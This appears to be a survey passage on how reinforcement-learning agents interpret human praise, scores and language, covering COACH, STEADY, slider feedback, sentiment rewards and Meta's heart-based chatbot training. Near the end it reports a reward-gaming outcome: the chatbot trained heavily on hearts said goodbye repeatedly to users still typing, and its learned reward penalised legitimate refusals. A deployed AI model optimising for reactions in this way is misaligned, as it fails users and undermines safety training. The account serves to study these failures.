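Policy Shaping and strategy-aware learning both assume that an action is either right or wrong, whatever the agent did before. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this assumption with another virtual dog. Participants had to train it to reach a goal quickly without crossing a patch of green cells. The researchers told participants the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task and showed them how it behaved. A bad dog walked straight across the green, an alright dog took a detour around it, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

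The dog behaved as described for the first two episodes. In the third, every dog took the detour, so all the teachers saw the same first step. On a scale from −50 to 50, they gave that step an average of 9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if alright and −10.8 if good. The sign of their feedback depended on whether the step was an improvement or a disappointment compared with the dog's earlier behavior.

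This is a serious problem for a method that counts labels. Suppose a teacher praises the detour three times while the dog is performing badly and criticises it three times once the dog has improved. In Policy Shaping, Δ returns to 0 and the program treats the detour as if it had received no feedback, even though the teacher has indicated that the detour is better than crossing the green and worse than the shortest route.

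COACH, the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues designed in response, treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the return the agent can expect from its current policy. Suppose crossing the green is worth 2, the detour 6 and the shortest route 10. If the dog always crosses the green, V is 2 and the detour has an advantage of 4. If it always takes the detour, V is 6 and the detour's advantage is 0. If it always takes the shortest route, V is 10 and the detour's advantage is −4.

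The advantage also explains why praise fades. As the dog takes the shortest route more often, V rises towards 10 and the advantage of that route falls towards 0. A teacher who stops praising a good action may be satisfied with it. An agent that collects rewards would treat the drop as bad news, but COACH leaves its policy alone when there is no feedback. When there is feedback, the basic version changes the policy's parameters θ by

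change in θ = α f ∇π(s, a)/π(s, a)

where f is the feedback, α is the learning rate and ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. Positive feedback makes the action more likely and negative feedback makes it less likely. Dividing by π(s, a), the current probability of the action, gives more weight to feedback on actions the agent seldom takes, which makes up for their rarity. MacGlashan and colleagues show that the policy then converges to a local optimum, meaning one that no small change can improve, if the feedback equals the advantage on average.

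If a teacher's feedback is too high by the same amount for every action in a state, the excess adds random variation but doesn't change the average direction of learning, because the probabilities of all the actions can't rise at once. The excess cancels out only if she comments on all actions equally often, so a bonus added to her praise for good moves won't cancel out if she says nothing about bad ones.

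The experiment is stronger evidence that feedback depends on the agent's policy than that it equals the advantage. If feedback equalled the advantage, an alright dog that took its usual detour should have received about 0, but it received −18.3, which was lower than the score for a good dog that had got worse. The teachers may have expected the alright dog to have learned something from the first two episodes and compared it with that expectation, which a program can't observe. COACH also relies on the teacher to judge the agent's current policy from its behaviour, which is easier with a dog on a small grid than with a robot that does dozens of jobs.

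### The same remarks under different rules

| Rule | What praise is taken to mean | "Marvellous" compared with "good" | Silence | Numbers still to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up rewards | An amount to collect | A larger amount | Usually 0 | Value of each word, zero point, discount factor |
| TAMER | The merit of one action | A higher merit | No update | Value of each word, delay curve |
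| Policy Shaping | The action was right | The same | No label | C |
| Strategy-aware learning | The action was right | The same | Evidence that depends on the teacher's habits | ε, and μ⁺ and μ⁻ or a range for them |
| COACH | The action was better than usual | A larger change | No change | Value of each word, learning rate, length of traces |

The rules can give different results even for a very short lesson. Suppose a robot turns left twice at a junction and hears "good" each time, then turns right once and hears "marvellous". TAMER predicts more approval for turning right, so it turns right under any table that scores "marvellous" above "good". Policy Shaping has two labels for left and one for right, so with C at 0.8 it gives left a 94 per cent chance of being correct and right an 80 per cent chance. COACH, with its values of 1 for praise and 4 for strong praise, moves towards turning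 right if it started with no preference, because one strong remark outweighs two ordinary ones.

Policy Shaping is the wrong choice here if the teacher meant that turning right was better, because it discards the intensity of her praise, and the robot would need several more lessons to learn a preference she had already expressed. But if she says "marvellous" mainly for variety, as some of the AIBO teachers may have done, discarding intensity keeps the robot from learning a preference she doesn't have. Policy Shaping suits a task where moves are plainly right or wrong, where the speech recogniser makes mistakes and where the task's own reward can determine which of several acceptable moves is best.

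A designer could keep some of the intensity of praise by giving stronger words a higher C. If a teacher's stronger praise turned out to be more reliable, "good" might have a C of 0.7 and "marvellous" a C of 0.9. This would be a conversion table again, but the designer could test its entries. It would still treat "marvellous" as a sign of confidence, even though a teacher can be quite sure that a move was only just good enough.

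Strategy-aware learning best suits a teacher who says little but has steady habits, particularly when the agent has only a few possible tasks to choose from. It also ignores the intensity of praise, and it can misread silence when the teacher has simply gone to answer the door. COACH is better suited to skills that improve by degrees, such as driving smoothly, and to a teacher who raises her standards as the agent improves. Because it uses intensity, the designer must again decide how much more "marvellous" should count than "good". That decision affects how far each remark moves the policy, and in a short lesson it can determine what the robot ends up doing.

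MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that adding up praise has had some success, as with Cobot and in training a prosthetic arm. It may also be the best option if a teacher can be persuaded to reward only the result she wants and let the robot work out how to reach it, though few of the people in these experiments taught that way without being asked.

All five rules assume that a remark is about something the agent has already done. Most of Sophie's teachers violated that assumption when they rewarded an empty bowl on a shelf, and all five rules would have credited the wrong action. Cederborg and colleagues cite one algorithm, from 2012, that can use feedback intended for actions the learner hasn't taken yet.

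## Learning each teacher's words and scale

All five rules just compared require someone to specify in advance which remarks are praise. Strategy-aware learning can estimate what a teacher's silence means, but only after someone has specified which key or word means "right". A program could also learn which words mean "right" from the teacher herself, along with how high and how widely spread her scores are. To do that, it must compare her feedback with something else, such as moves of known quality or scores she gave earlier.

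### Words learned from moves with known answers

Austermann and Yamada designed AIBO's games to learn how each teacher expresses approval and disapproval. The program could check whether each move was right, so it could treat whatever the teacher did next as an example of one or the other. Nobody had to transcribe the teacher's remarks or supply a list of words.

The program first groups similar remarks. For speech, it runs two recognisers at once. One transcribes the remark as a free sequence of Japanese speech sounds, and the other finds the closest match among the whole utterances stored so far. If the free transcription fits clearly better, the program stores the remark as a new utterance. Otherwise it uses the remark to refine the stored one. A phrase that a teacher repeats should therefore end up as a single item, although the program doesn't identify the words in it. The program also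 sorts remarks by pitch and loudness into two to ten groups. It sorts touches by duration because AIBO's sensors did not register pressure. Touches shorter than half a second were usually hits, and longer ones were strokes.

It then links each item to approval or disapproval with the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a 1972 model of how animals learn to associate a signal with something that matters to them. After a good move, the strength V_A of the link between item A and approval changes by

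ΔV_A = αβ(λ − V_all)

where α and β are learning rates and V_all is the combined strength of all the links to approval. The value of λ is 1 if A occurred after the move and 0 if it did not.

Suppose αβ is 0.2 and the teacher has often patted the robot's head after good moves, giving the pat a link of strength 0.5, while no other signal has a link yet. AIBO turns over a matching pair, and she pats it and says "well done" for the first time. Both links grow by 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.1, to 0.6 for the pat and 0.1 for the phrase. Without the pat's existing link, the phrase would have gained 0.2. Psychologists call this blocking. It is useful with a teacher who always pats the robot but keeps changing her words, because the program relies mainly on the pat. A link also weakens when a good move passes without the signal, so the program can gradually drop a phrase that she has stopped using or said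 by mistake.

The program was 95.97 per cent accurate with speech, prosody and touch, and 83.53 per cent accurate with speech alone, when trained on nine tenths of each person's recorded feedback and tested on the rest. Always answering "approval" would have been about 55 per cent accurate. Information about which moves were good also helped the program group utterances. When a remark resembled several stored utterances, the program favoured those already linked to the kind of feedback expected for that move. Without this preference, accuracy fell to 77.42 per cent for speech alone and 93.95 per cent for all three signals. The program learned from recordings after the games, and Austermann and Yamada did not settle whether feedback learned in a virtual game would carry over to a real task.

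The program learns whether a signal is positive or negative, but not how intense it is. The strength of a link mostly depends on how regularly the signal follows good moves. A "good" that the teacher says twenty times will usually have a stronger link than a "marvellous" she says twice, so a designer who used link strengths as rewards would usually give routine praise a larger reward value than rare praise. To learn intensity in the same way, the program would need moves of several known degrees of merit, and the teacher would have to see the same degrees in them. Choosing a nearly matching pair of cards might serve as a move of intermediate merit, if people agreed on which pairs nearly match.

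Every new teacher also has to play the games before the robot can understand her. Austermann and Yamada consider this acceptable for a household robot, which has few users and interacts with them often.

### When the program knows neither the task nor the words

A program can learn what a teacher's signals mean without knowing which moves are right, as long as she uses the signals consistently. Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues (2014), in *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions*, gave a program a list of possible tasks but did not tell it which one the teacher wanted, or which of her signals meant "correct" and which "incorrect". For each task, the program works out what her signals would mean if that were the one she wanted. Each signal keeps a single meaning only under the right task.

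Their example is a T-shaped world with the goal at either the left or the right end of the bar. The teacher might whistle after some moves and clap after others.

| Robot's move | Teacher's signal | If the goal is on the left, the move was | If the goal is on the right, the move was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up the stem | Whistle | Correct | Correct |
| Down the stem | Clap | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Left along the bar | Whistle | Correct | Incorrect |
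| Right along the bar | Clap | Incorrect | Correct |

If the goal is on the left, a whistle always means "correct" and a clap always means "incorrect". If the goal is on the right, a whistle means "correct" on the stem but "incorrect" on the bar, so a teacher who uses her signals consistently must want the robot to go left.

If the robot only moves along the bar, two interpretations fit equally well. Either a whistle means "correct" and the goal is on the left, or it means "incorrect" and the goal is on the right. More moves along the bar would not settle this, however consistent the teacher was. Moves on the stem show what a whistle means but not where the goal is, so the robot needs both kinds of move. In a corridor with no stem, it could never decide. Grizou and colleagues therefore had the program choose actions that would reduce its uncertainty about both the signals and the task. In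 a simulated grid, this identified the goal in fewer steps than choosing actions to reduce uncertainty about the task alone.

Real signals vary each time, so the program has to measure how well they fit each task. For a candidate task ξ, it sets aside one signal, trains a classifier on the others with the labels that ξ implies, and calculates how probable the missing signal is according to that classifier. It does this for every signal in turn and multiplies the results:

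P(D | ξ) ≈ p(e₁ | s₁, a₁, ξ, θ₋₁) × p(e₂ | s₂, a₂, ξ, θ₋₂) × …

Here D is everything observed so far, e₁ is the signal after action a₁ in state s₁, and θ₋₁ is the classifier trained without that signal. The program accepts a task when its score is more than nine times the score of any other task.

Grizou and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 cells, any of which could be the goal. The signals were recordings of brain activity from people who had silently judged a device's movements as right or wrong. Programs that use such signals normally need a calibration session of 30 to 40 minutes. The new method needed none, and every first goal it identified was correct. Classifiers calibrated on 200 to 400 examples got the first goal right only about three quarters of the time, even with the clearest recordings. In one run, with recordings that a calibrated classifier could read with 80 per cent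 accuracy, the program needed 85 steps to identify the first goal and 49 more for the second. The second took fewer steps because the program could use the first goal to work out what all the earlier signals had meant.

The program could not identify a goal within 500 steps when the artificial signals were so unclear that a calibrated classifier would classify them correctly less than 60 per cent of the time. Austermann and Yamada's accuracy for speech alone suggests that words of praise would be clear enough, but few people would judge 85 moves by a robot that had not yet understood anything they said.

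A live teacher may also be less consistent than a recording. Grizou and colleagues point out that people may change how they behave if a robot doesn't seem to understand them. People may also judge the same move differently as the robot improves, as MacGlashan and colleagues found with the virtual dog that took a detour. The program would then receive contradictory signals for the same action and might favour the wrong task.

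The method also works only if the teacher's task is on the program's list, an assumption that the thesis *Learning from Unlabeled Interaction Frames* makes too. A robot whose list contains 25 positions can learn to wait at one of them, but not to wait there only in the evening. The experiments used only two meanings, and Grizou and colleagues note that more meanings would require more examples. Learning "good" and "marvellous" as separate signals would therefore take longer, and the program would have to predict, for each task on the list, which moves deserved which word.

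Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020), in *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions*, make the problem easier by fixing the meaning of praise. Their robot uses a reward for the task, or feedback it already knows to mean "correct" or "wrong", to learn what the teacher's gestures mean. Suppose the teacher points the same way at ten junctions in a maze. The robot tries different actions at the first few and finds that turning left works whenever it sees that gesture. It can then turn left at the remaining junctions without trying anything else. They report that this sped up learning in simulation and on a real robot, and that the teacher had to give fewer signals.

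A designer could presumably use the task's reward to work out whether an unfamiliar word is praise. A word that keeps following moves that turn out to bring a high return is probably praise. This method would need no list of tasks, but the task would need a reward of its own.

### Correcting a teacher's scores

When a teacher types scores from 0 to 10, higher is better, but the boundary between her criticism and her praise is unknown. Yu and colleagues designed STEADY (Stabilizing TEacher Assessment DYnamics) to estimate that boundary by sorting her scores into a positive and a negative group. Of the first 20 scores, those above their average go into the positive group and the rest go into the negative group.

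After that, the program tries each new score in both groups and keeps it where it leaves the groups further apart. It measures the separation with the Wasserstein distance, the average amount the scores in one group would have to move to match those in the other. If every positive score is at least as high as every negative one, the distance is the difference between the two averages. The table shows what happens when two invented teachers each give a 7.

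| Teacher | Positive scores so far | Negative scores so far | Distance if 7 is positive | Distance if 7 is negative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 7, 8, 9 | 2, 3, 4 | 4.75 | 4.00 | Praise |
| Generous | 9, 9, 10 | 5, 6, 7 | 2.75 | 3.08 | Criticism |

STEADY sets a separate zero for each teacher, which a designer with a fixed table cannot do. Subtracting 5 from every score would have treated both 7s as equal praise.

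The boundary also depends on how many scores each group already contains, because one more score moves the average of a large group less. With averages of 8 and 3 and groups of equal size, the boundary is at 5.5. If the teacher has mostly praised, with 60 positive scores and 20 negative ones, it falls to about 4.3, so a 5 would count as praise. Another rule counteracts this effect. When a new score lies within three standard deviations of both averages, the program usually swaps the lowest positive score with the highest negative score, which reduces the overlap between the groups.

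STEADY then gives each score a weight, which Yu and colleagues call a confidence degree. Let p be the share of the score's own group that lies between the two groups' averages, and q the share that lies between the group's own average and the score. The weights are

beyond its group's average, away from the other group: 1 + p + q

on the side nearer the other group: 1 − p + q

The agent receives this weight as its reward, with a plus sign for praise and a minus sign for criticism. Suppose the positive scores follow a bell curve with an average of 8 and a standard deviation of 1, and the negative scores average 3. A 9 then has a weight of about 1.84, a 7 has 0.84, and a 6 has 0.98. A 6 is closer to criticism than a 7, so it should probably count for less, and the printed formula may contain a mistake.

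To test STEADY, Yu and colleagues trained 45 TAMER agents in each condition, each on one worker's feedback, and ran every agent ten times on the robot. The agents trained with STEADY had an average return 4.22 higher than those trained on good/bad labels and 5.12 higher than those trained on raw scores with 5 subtracted. They also did better than agents trained with two simpler corrections, by 4.99 over treating every score above 5 as praise and the rest as criticism, and by 6.07 over comparing each score with the average of the last 20.

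Labels cut at 5, which discard the intensity of the raw scores, did about as well as the scores themselves. STEADY's advantage could have come from finding a better boundary for each teacher, from weighting the scores, or from both. Yu and colleagues did not test its labels without the weights, so the result doesn't show whether intensity helped. They also used the same workers' scores to develop and evaluate the method. A test with new teachers and a different task would be more convincing.

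Comparing each score with only the last 20 gave poor results, although it seems suited to a teacher whose standard shifts. This method labels some good moves as bad whenever the robot has a run of successes. STEADY avoids this by keeping all the teacher's scores, but that makes it slow to adjust to a new standard. It can also treat poor moves as praised early on, because if the robot's first 20 moves are all poor, the best of them count as praise until better moves come along. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their short experiment did not address changes over longer periods.

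### Scores beside earlier examples

A designer can also try to keep the teacher's scale steady while she is scoring by reminding her of the scores she gave before. *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents an interface that shows four earlier attempts and their scores beside each new one. Two are the attempts with the closest predicted returns to the new one, and the other two are those in which the robot moved most similarly. The teacher gives the whole attempt a score from 0 to 10. She can skip it if it is too hard to judge, and she can revise the earlier scores.

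Revising old scores matters because a teacher's standard may shift once she has seen what the robot can do. If the best early attempt got a 9 and later ones are far better, she can lower the 9 instead of squeezing the later ones between 9 and 10. The examples might also lead her to copy the score of the most similar one, which would make her scores look consistent even when the original score was careless.

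Liu and colleagues found that about 300 scores were enough to train a simulated robot arm to press a button well. At most four people took part, and all of them had the examples when scoring, so it is unclear how much the examples helped. Most of their other results came from a scripted teacher that calculated scores from the true reward, sometimes with random errors added.

### From scores to comparisons

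Liu and colleagues turn the scores into comparisons instead of using them as rewards. Each comparison records only that the teacher scored one attempt higher than another. Because 300 scores provide 44,850 pairs, this makes good use of her time. The program then looks for a reward function whose returns put the attempts in the same order as her scores. It uses the model of noisy choice that Skalse and colleagues analysed, with β, the teacher's consistency, set to 1.

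The size of the gap between two scores still has some influence. If the scores differ by d points, the program doesn't treat the preference as certain, but trains the model to predict it with probability

1 − 1/[2(d + 2)²]

A gap of 1 point gives a probability of about 94.4 per cent, and a gap of 10 gives about 99.7. With the setting Liu and colleagues used, the probability never falls below 87.5 per cent, although they describe it as approaching 50 per cent when scores are similar. The program therefore assigns a high probability even when the teacher barely distinguished two attempts.

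The conversion also compresses her scale. To produce those probabilities, the returns would have to differ by about 2.8 when her scores differ by 1 point and by about 5.7 when they differ by 10. But ten 1-point steps would add up to 28, so no reward function can match every pair, and training produces a compromise. The learned reward therefore roughly preserves the order of her scores but not the distances between them. In simulations with moderate scoring errors, this conversion still worked better than treating every preference as certain. With larger errors, it helped in the button task but not in a simpler running task.

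Comparisons can also reduce the effect of drift. Ji and Chen built Pref-GUIDE on an earlier system called GUIDE, in which a person watches the agent and continuously gives scores between −1 and 1. GUIDE adds these scores to the task's reward, which arrives only at the end of an attempt. It also trains a model to reproduce the scores so the model can take over when the person leaves. If the person's standard shifts during the lesson, the model is trained to reproduce the shift too, although nothing in the agent's behaviour explains it.

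Pref-GUIDE trains the model on comparisons between nearby moments instead. If each score follows the earlier formula, s = a + b q(x) + d(t) + e, the difference between two scores is

s₁ − s₂ = b(q₁ − q₂) + (d₁ − d₂) + (e₁ − e₂)

Her general level a cancels out. If the moments are only a few seconds apart, d₁ and d₂ are almost equal, so the drift nearly cancels too. The inconsistency remains, and it matters most when the two moments are about equally good. This is often true of nearby moments, which limits how short the period can usefully be.

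### What comparisons leave open

A teacher who compares two clips doesn't need an absolute scale, so nobody has to decide whether a 5 is praise. But her answers also can't determine where zero lies on the reward scale. If the designer adds a constant c to every reward, the returns of two n-step clips both rise by cn, so the difference between them stays the same and the rewards fit her comparisons just as well as before. The unknown constant matters when episodes can differ in length, as with the two routes of three and two steps.

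In Liu and colleagues' experiments, every attempt at a given task was the same length, so the missing zero point had no effect. A designer who uses the learned reward in a task that ends on success still has to set the zero point. Comparisons between clips of different lengths could help, but the teacher would need to know what happens after the shorter clip ends. She might prefer the shorter clip because the robot reached her sooner, or only because the robot spent less time doing something she disliked.

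The size of the rewards is also undetermined. In the model of noisy choice, the probability of a preference depends on β times the difference between the two returns, so doubling every reward and halving β gives the same probabilities. Setting β to 1 does not solve this, because rewards are then measured in units of the teacher's inconsistency, and a careful teacher appears to have stronger preferences than a careless one. Liu and colleagues found that their learned rewards were on a very different scale from the true ones, but this did not affect what the agent learned. This is expected when the agent has no other reward, but the scale would matter if the designer added the learned reward to a task's own reward.

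The relative distances between words depend on the assumed form of the teacher's errors. Suppose she prefers a "good" move to an unremarkable one 75 per cent of the time, and an "excellent" move to an unremarkable one 99 per cent of the time. If the unremarkable move is worth 0, "excellent" is about 4.2 times as valuable as "good" under the model above, but about 3.4 times as valuable if her errors follow a bell curve. The threshold in the earlier example of two routes without discounting was 4, so the same answers favour different routes under these two standard models. A designer would need very many comparisons to tell which model describes her better.

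### Sliders between two options

A teacher could also say directly how much better one clip is. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) showed people two paths a robot could take and asked them to place a slider anywhere between a strong preference for one and a strong preference for the other, with the middle meaning that the two were equally good.

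People may use a slider differently even if they have the same preferences, so the model includes a personal setting. If r(P) and r(Q) are the rewards of the two paths, the slider position of a teacher who makes no errors is

ψ = [r(P) − r(Q)]/(αδ)

up to a limit of 1 in either direction. Here δ is the largest difference between any two paths, and α is the fraction of it at which she pushes the slider all the way. Suppose δ is 10 and P is better than Q by 4. A teacher with an α of 1 puts the slider at 0.4, while one with an α of 0.5 puts it at 0.8. The program estimates α along with her preferences. If she often goes to the end of the slider, for example, her α is probably low.

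This accounts for both parts of scale use. Judging two paths together removes the effect of a teacher's general level, and α adjusts for how widely she spreads her answers. The program now gets the distances between rewards from the slider, so it relies less on her errors to infer them, but it has to assume that she moves the slider in proportion to the difference in reward. It still learns only differences, so it does not determine which reward counts as zero.

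Wilde and colleagues tested sliders in two online studies, with 18 and 14 people, in which a robot served a drink. The robot's paths differed in features such as which drink it brought, how fast it moved and whether it carried the drink over a pan. After ten questions, a model trained on slider answers predicted a person's further answers better than one trained on choices between "A", "B" and "about equal" (p < 0.001). But this main test used slider questions, which suited the model trained on sliders. When people rated the path the robot chose for them, their ratings did not differ significantly between the two methods.

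People found the three-way choice slightly easier than the slider (p < 0.01) and did not rate the slider as significantly more expressive. They also seem to have used the slider imprecisely. From pilot trials, Wilde and colleagues set the standard deviation of the errors at 0.35, so a person who intended 0.4 would land outside the range from 0.05 to 0.75 about a third of the time. The researchers suspected that this high figure meant their model of the errors was inaccurate. A slider can still be worth using because even an imprecise answer separates a slight preference from a strong one, though a designer can't infer much from the difference between 0.4 and 0.5.

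### More than one teacher

Estimating each teacher's scale doesn't by itself make two teachers' feedback comparable. STEADY corrects each person's scores separately, and a reward learned for one person doesn't determine how much her approval should count relative to someone else's. Kharyal and colleagues avoided this problem by training a separate reward model for each rater. That works if each person has her own robot, but a family that shares one needs a common scale.

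The designer could convert every teacher's scores to the same average and spread. This is fair if they have all watched the same behaviour. If one teacher worked with the robot in its first week and another in its tenth, it would wrongly erase the improvement. A better method is to have everyone score some of the same clips. Suppose Anna gives two shared clips 4 and 8, and Ben gives them 7 and 9. Ben's scores can then be converted to Anna's scale with

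Anna's score = 4 + 2 × (Ben's score − 7)

so an 8 from Ben counts as a 6 from Anna. Two clips are far too few, however. If Ben had given the better clip an 8 instead of a 9, the 2 in the formula would become a 4, and his 8 would count as an 8. Yu and colleagues' workers missed their own earlier scores by more than one point on about 42 per cent of clips, so slips of this size would be common. With dozens of shared clips, they would largely average out. If Anna and Ben gave credit for different things, though, no formula of this kind would make their scores agree.

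The conversion also assumes that Anna and Ben were equally pleased with the shared clips. Ben may have given higher scores because he uses high numbers for everything or because he liked the robot's behaviour more, and the scores would look the same either way. A designer who puts the two teachers on a common scale is therefore also deciding how much each person's satisfaction should count. Giving both the same influence is reasonable, but the designer cannot justify that choice from the scores alone.

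## Sentiment analysis and language models as converters

A system needs many remarks or scores from a teacher to estimate her scale. A program that already handles ordinary language can assign a value to her first remark, even if no designer thought to list the phrase. Jeon and colleagues, for example, used a general sentiment tool's scores as rewards for their table-balancing robot. Other systems also work out what a remark was about, or have a language model judge it in context.

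### From sentiment to what the teacher values

If a robot passes through the kitchen and the living room and its owner says "good job", she hasn't revealed which room she wanted it in. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* treats this as a regression problem. The program splits each utterance into a sentiment score ζ and a list f₁, f₂, … of the task features it refers to. It then looks for the feature values w₁, w₂, … that best explain the scores:

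ζ = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + error

The agent's reward for an action is the sum of the values of that action's features. The sentiment score is therefore evidence about the reward, not the reward itself.

The researchers tested this in a game in which a learner had eight seconds to steer a robot to collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 each. Only the teacher could see what each shape was worth, and she sent chat messages between rounds. After "good job", the program counts the shapes the robot has just collected. After "top left would have been better", it counts the shapes in that corner, and after a remark about blue squares, it uses only blue squares. It then rescales the counts to add up to 1. To measure sentiment, it takes the message's VADER score, which ranges from −1 to 1, and multiplies it by 30.

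Suppose the robot collects two pink squares and two blue squares, and the teacher writes "Keep it up excellent", which scores 17. Each kind of square gets an f of ½. The program starts with an estimate of 0 and a variance of 25 for every feature, and it assumes an error variance of ½ in the sentiment. The estimate for each kind of square then becomes

12.5 × 17/(12.5 + 0.5) = 16.3

In the next round the robot collects only blue squares, and she writes "Not a good move", which scores −10. The estimate for blue squares falls to about −9. The estimate for pink squares rises to about 40, although the robot didn't collect any this round, because the praise in the first round must have been for them. A program that credited each remark only to the shapes just collected would have left the estimate for pink squares unchanged.

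An estimate of 40 is four times the highest value a shape can have. This does little harm in the game, where the robot mainly needs to know which shapes to collect and which to avoid, but it shows that the numbers don't measure what the teacher wants. The researchers chose the multiplier of 30 by grid search, trying many values and keeping the one that worked best. They could do this because they knew the true value of every shape, which the designer of a household robot would not know.

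A "pragmatic" version of the program adds two rules about what people leave unsaid. It treats a message with neutral sentiment, such as "pink circles", as positive and scores it 15. After each message, it also lowers its estimates for features the teacher didn't mention, using a score of −30. Naming a shape without praise therefore scores slightly higher than "The light-blue squares are high valued", which VADER scores at 13.

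First, 104 pairs of people played ten rounds each to provide examples of natural teaching. Teachers evaluated the learner's behaviour in 63 per cent of rounds, described the shapes in 34 per cent and said what the learner should have done in 6 per cent. They mostly described the shapes at first and turned to praise as the learner improved. Another 148 people then each taught one of three programs. The third was a small neural network trained on the games between people to predict the shapes' values directly from a message and the robot's behaviour.

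| Learner | Average score, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| Sentiment only ("literal") | 34.7% |
| Sentiment with the two extra rules ("pragmatic") | 42.8% |
| Neural network | 35.0% |
| Human learner | 44.3% |

The pragmatic program did significantly better than the literal one, and nearly as well as people, who had the advantage of seeing their score after each round. The extra rules helped most with descriptive messages. When the programs learned from those alone, the pragmatic version scored 58.2 per cent on a set of test levels and the literal version 40.6. This improvement came from assumptions about why people mention some things and not others, not from a finer measure of enthusiasm. The study didn't include a version that kept only the sign of the sentiment, so it is unclear whether distinguishing "good" from "excellent" helped.

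### Sentiment as a filter

Krening, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Learning From Explanations Using Sentiment and Advice in RL*, used sentiment analysis only to sort sentences. Five people explained how to play the video game Mario Bros., and the program treated each positive or neutral sentence as advice about what to do and each negative one as a warning about what to avoid.

The agent in this system keeps a separate estimate of Q for each kind of object, such as a coin or an enemy. An advised action starts with a marker of +2,000, and an action to avoid starts with −2,000. "Jump on enemies" and "you absolutely must jump on enemies" have the same effect because both set the same marker. These values are far larger than any reward in the game, so they determine the agent's first choices. They are harmless because they are temporary. After the agent has followed a piece of advice a set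 number of times, such as 25, it drops the marker and relies on what it has learned from the game.

The sentiment tool often mistook advice for warnings because it had learned from film reviews, where words such as "shooting" and "hole" are rarely positive. For example, it classed "There are holes in the ground you should jump over" as negative, although the speaker was giving advice. Fewer than half of the free-form sentences that it classed as negative were warnings. Krening and colleagues then split each negative sentence into clauses and reclassified it as advice if at least half of the clauses were positive or neutral. This raised accuracy from 56 to 83 per cent for free explanations, and from 50 to 86 per cent when they had asked people for one action per object.

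The figure of 86 per cent is lower than the 91 per cent that a program would have scored by calling every sentence advice, because only 4 of the 44 sentences in that group were warnings. With the best participant's advice about chasms, Mario fell into 16 per cent of them after 400 rounds of learning, compared with 34 per cent without advice. That result supports the use of advice, but it doesn't test the filter, because the agents learned from answers to a fill-in form instead of the sorted sentences.

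Praise can be misread in the same way. "No bumps that time" is a compliment to a robot that usually hits the door frame, but a program that scores words without context could easily rate it as negative.

### Hearts from chatbot users

Companies that run chatbots receive far more reactions than any robot's owner could supply. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used the heart that people can attach to a reply from its Meta AI chatbot. Each reply counts as 1 if it has a heart and 0 if it doesn't.

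The group also considered thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and compared all three reactions with whether new users were still active in their second week. When the share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8 per cent higher. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5 per cent higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7 per cent lower odds. The company chose to treat hearts as praise partly because of this link with retention, and also because hearts were common enough and easy to interpret. However, a person who taps a heart may or may not mean that she plans to come back.

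Users give hearts to only about one message in a thousand. Han and colleagues trained a language model on a million examples to predict the chance that a reply would get a heart, and used the prediction as a reward. This restores a kind of intensity, since a reply that many people would give a heart scores higher than one that few would. But the score reflects only how many people react, so a heart from a delighted user counts the same as one given routinely.

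The training data also changed the scale of the scores. To give the model enough positive examples, the group raised the share of replies with hearts from 0.1 to 10 per cent. If the model fits those data well, a reply with a true 0.1 per cent chance of a heart scores about 10 per cent, and one with a true 1 per cent chance scores about 53 per cent. The order is unchanged, but a tenfold difference becomes about fivefold, which could matter to a designer who adds the scores to other rewards.

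Meta's chatbot already had rewards for helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The group trained three versions with different weights for hearts and gave each at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight for hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
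| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

A rise of 28 per cent means about 1,280 hearts per million prompts instead of 1,000. The 9.7 per cent increase is less certain. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from below 1 per cent to almost 19 per cent, and the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person may have sent many.

The frequent goodbyes arose because people often add a heart when a conversation ends, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was still typing. The chatbot tried to finish too early because its praise came at the end, whereas the robot arm in the earlier example, which earns "excellent" for each forward step, would be expected to put off finishing. Users also seldom give hearts to refusals, even proper ones, so the learned reward penalised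 them, and the group relied on the safety reward to compensate.

Few of the robot studies varied how much praise counted. Here the designers did, and tripling one weight from 0.1 to 0.3 changed what the public received. Users' heart reactions could not have shown the designers which weight was right, so they looked at the replies and the loss of helpfulness, and preferred 0.1.

### A judge for the user's next message

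Most chatbot users never tap a rating button, but their next message often shows what they thought of the last answer. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that trains a personal assistant on these messages while people use it. A second language model, the judge, takes the assistant's action and the user's reply as input and outputs a score of +1, −1 or 0. The system runs the judge several times and uses the majority score as the reward. A reply such as "That worked" should produce +1, and a repeated request should produce −1.

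"Marvellous" and "good" both become +1. Taking the majority also hides how divided the votes were, since three positive votes out of five give the same reward as five out of five. In a separate setting with tasks such as calling software tools, Wang and colleagues average the votes and add the result to the reward for the outcome. An average keeps more information, but a split vote shows that the judge model's answers vary, and needn't mean that the user was only mildly pleased.

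When a user's reply contains a correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the judge also writes a short hint. The program compares how likely the assistant's model is to produce each word of its answer with and without the hint, and moves the model towards the probabilities it gives with the hint. This part of the training uses what the user said without turning it into a score.

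Wang and colleagues tested the system on users simulated by another language model. A student wanted homework that didn't look machine-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. They counted the sessions before the assistant's first answer suited the user three times in a row. When the three users shared one model, the assistant needed an average of 14.1 sessions with votes alone, 29.7 with hints alone, and 10.3 with both. Hints carry more information than votes, but many replies don't contain a hint.

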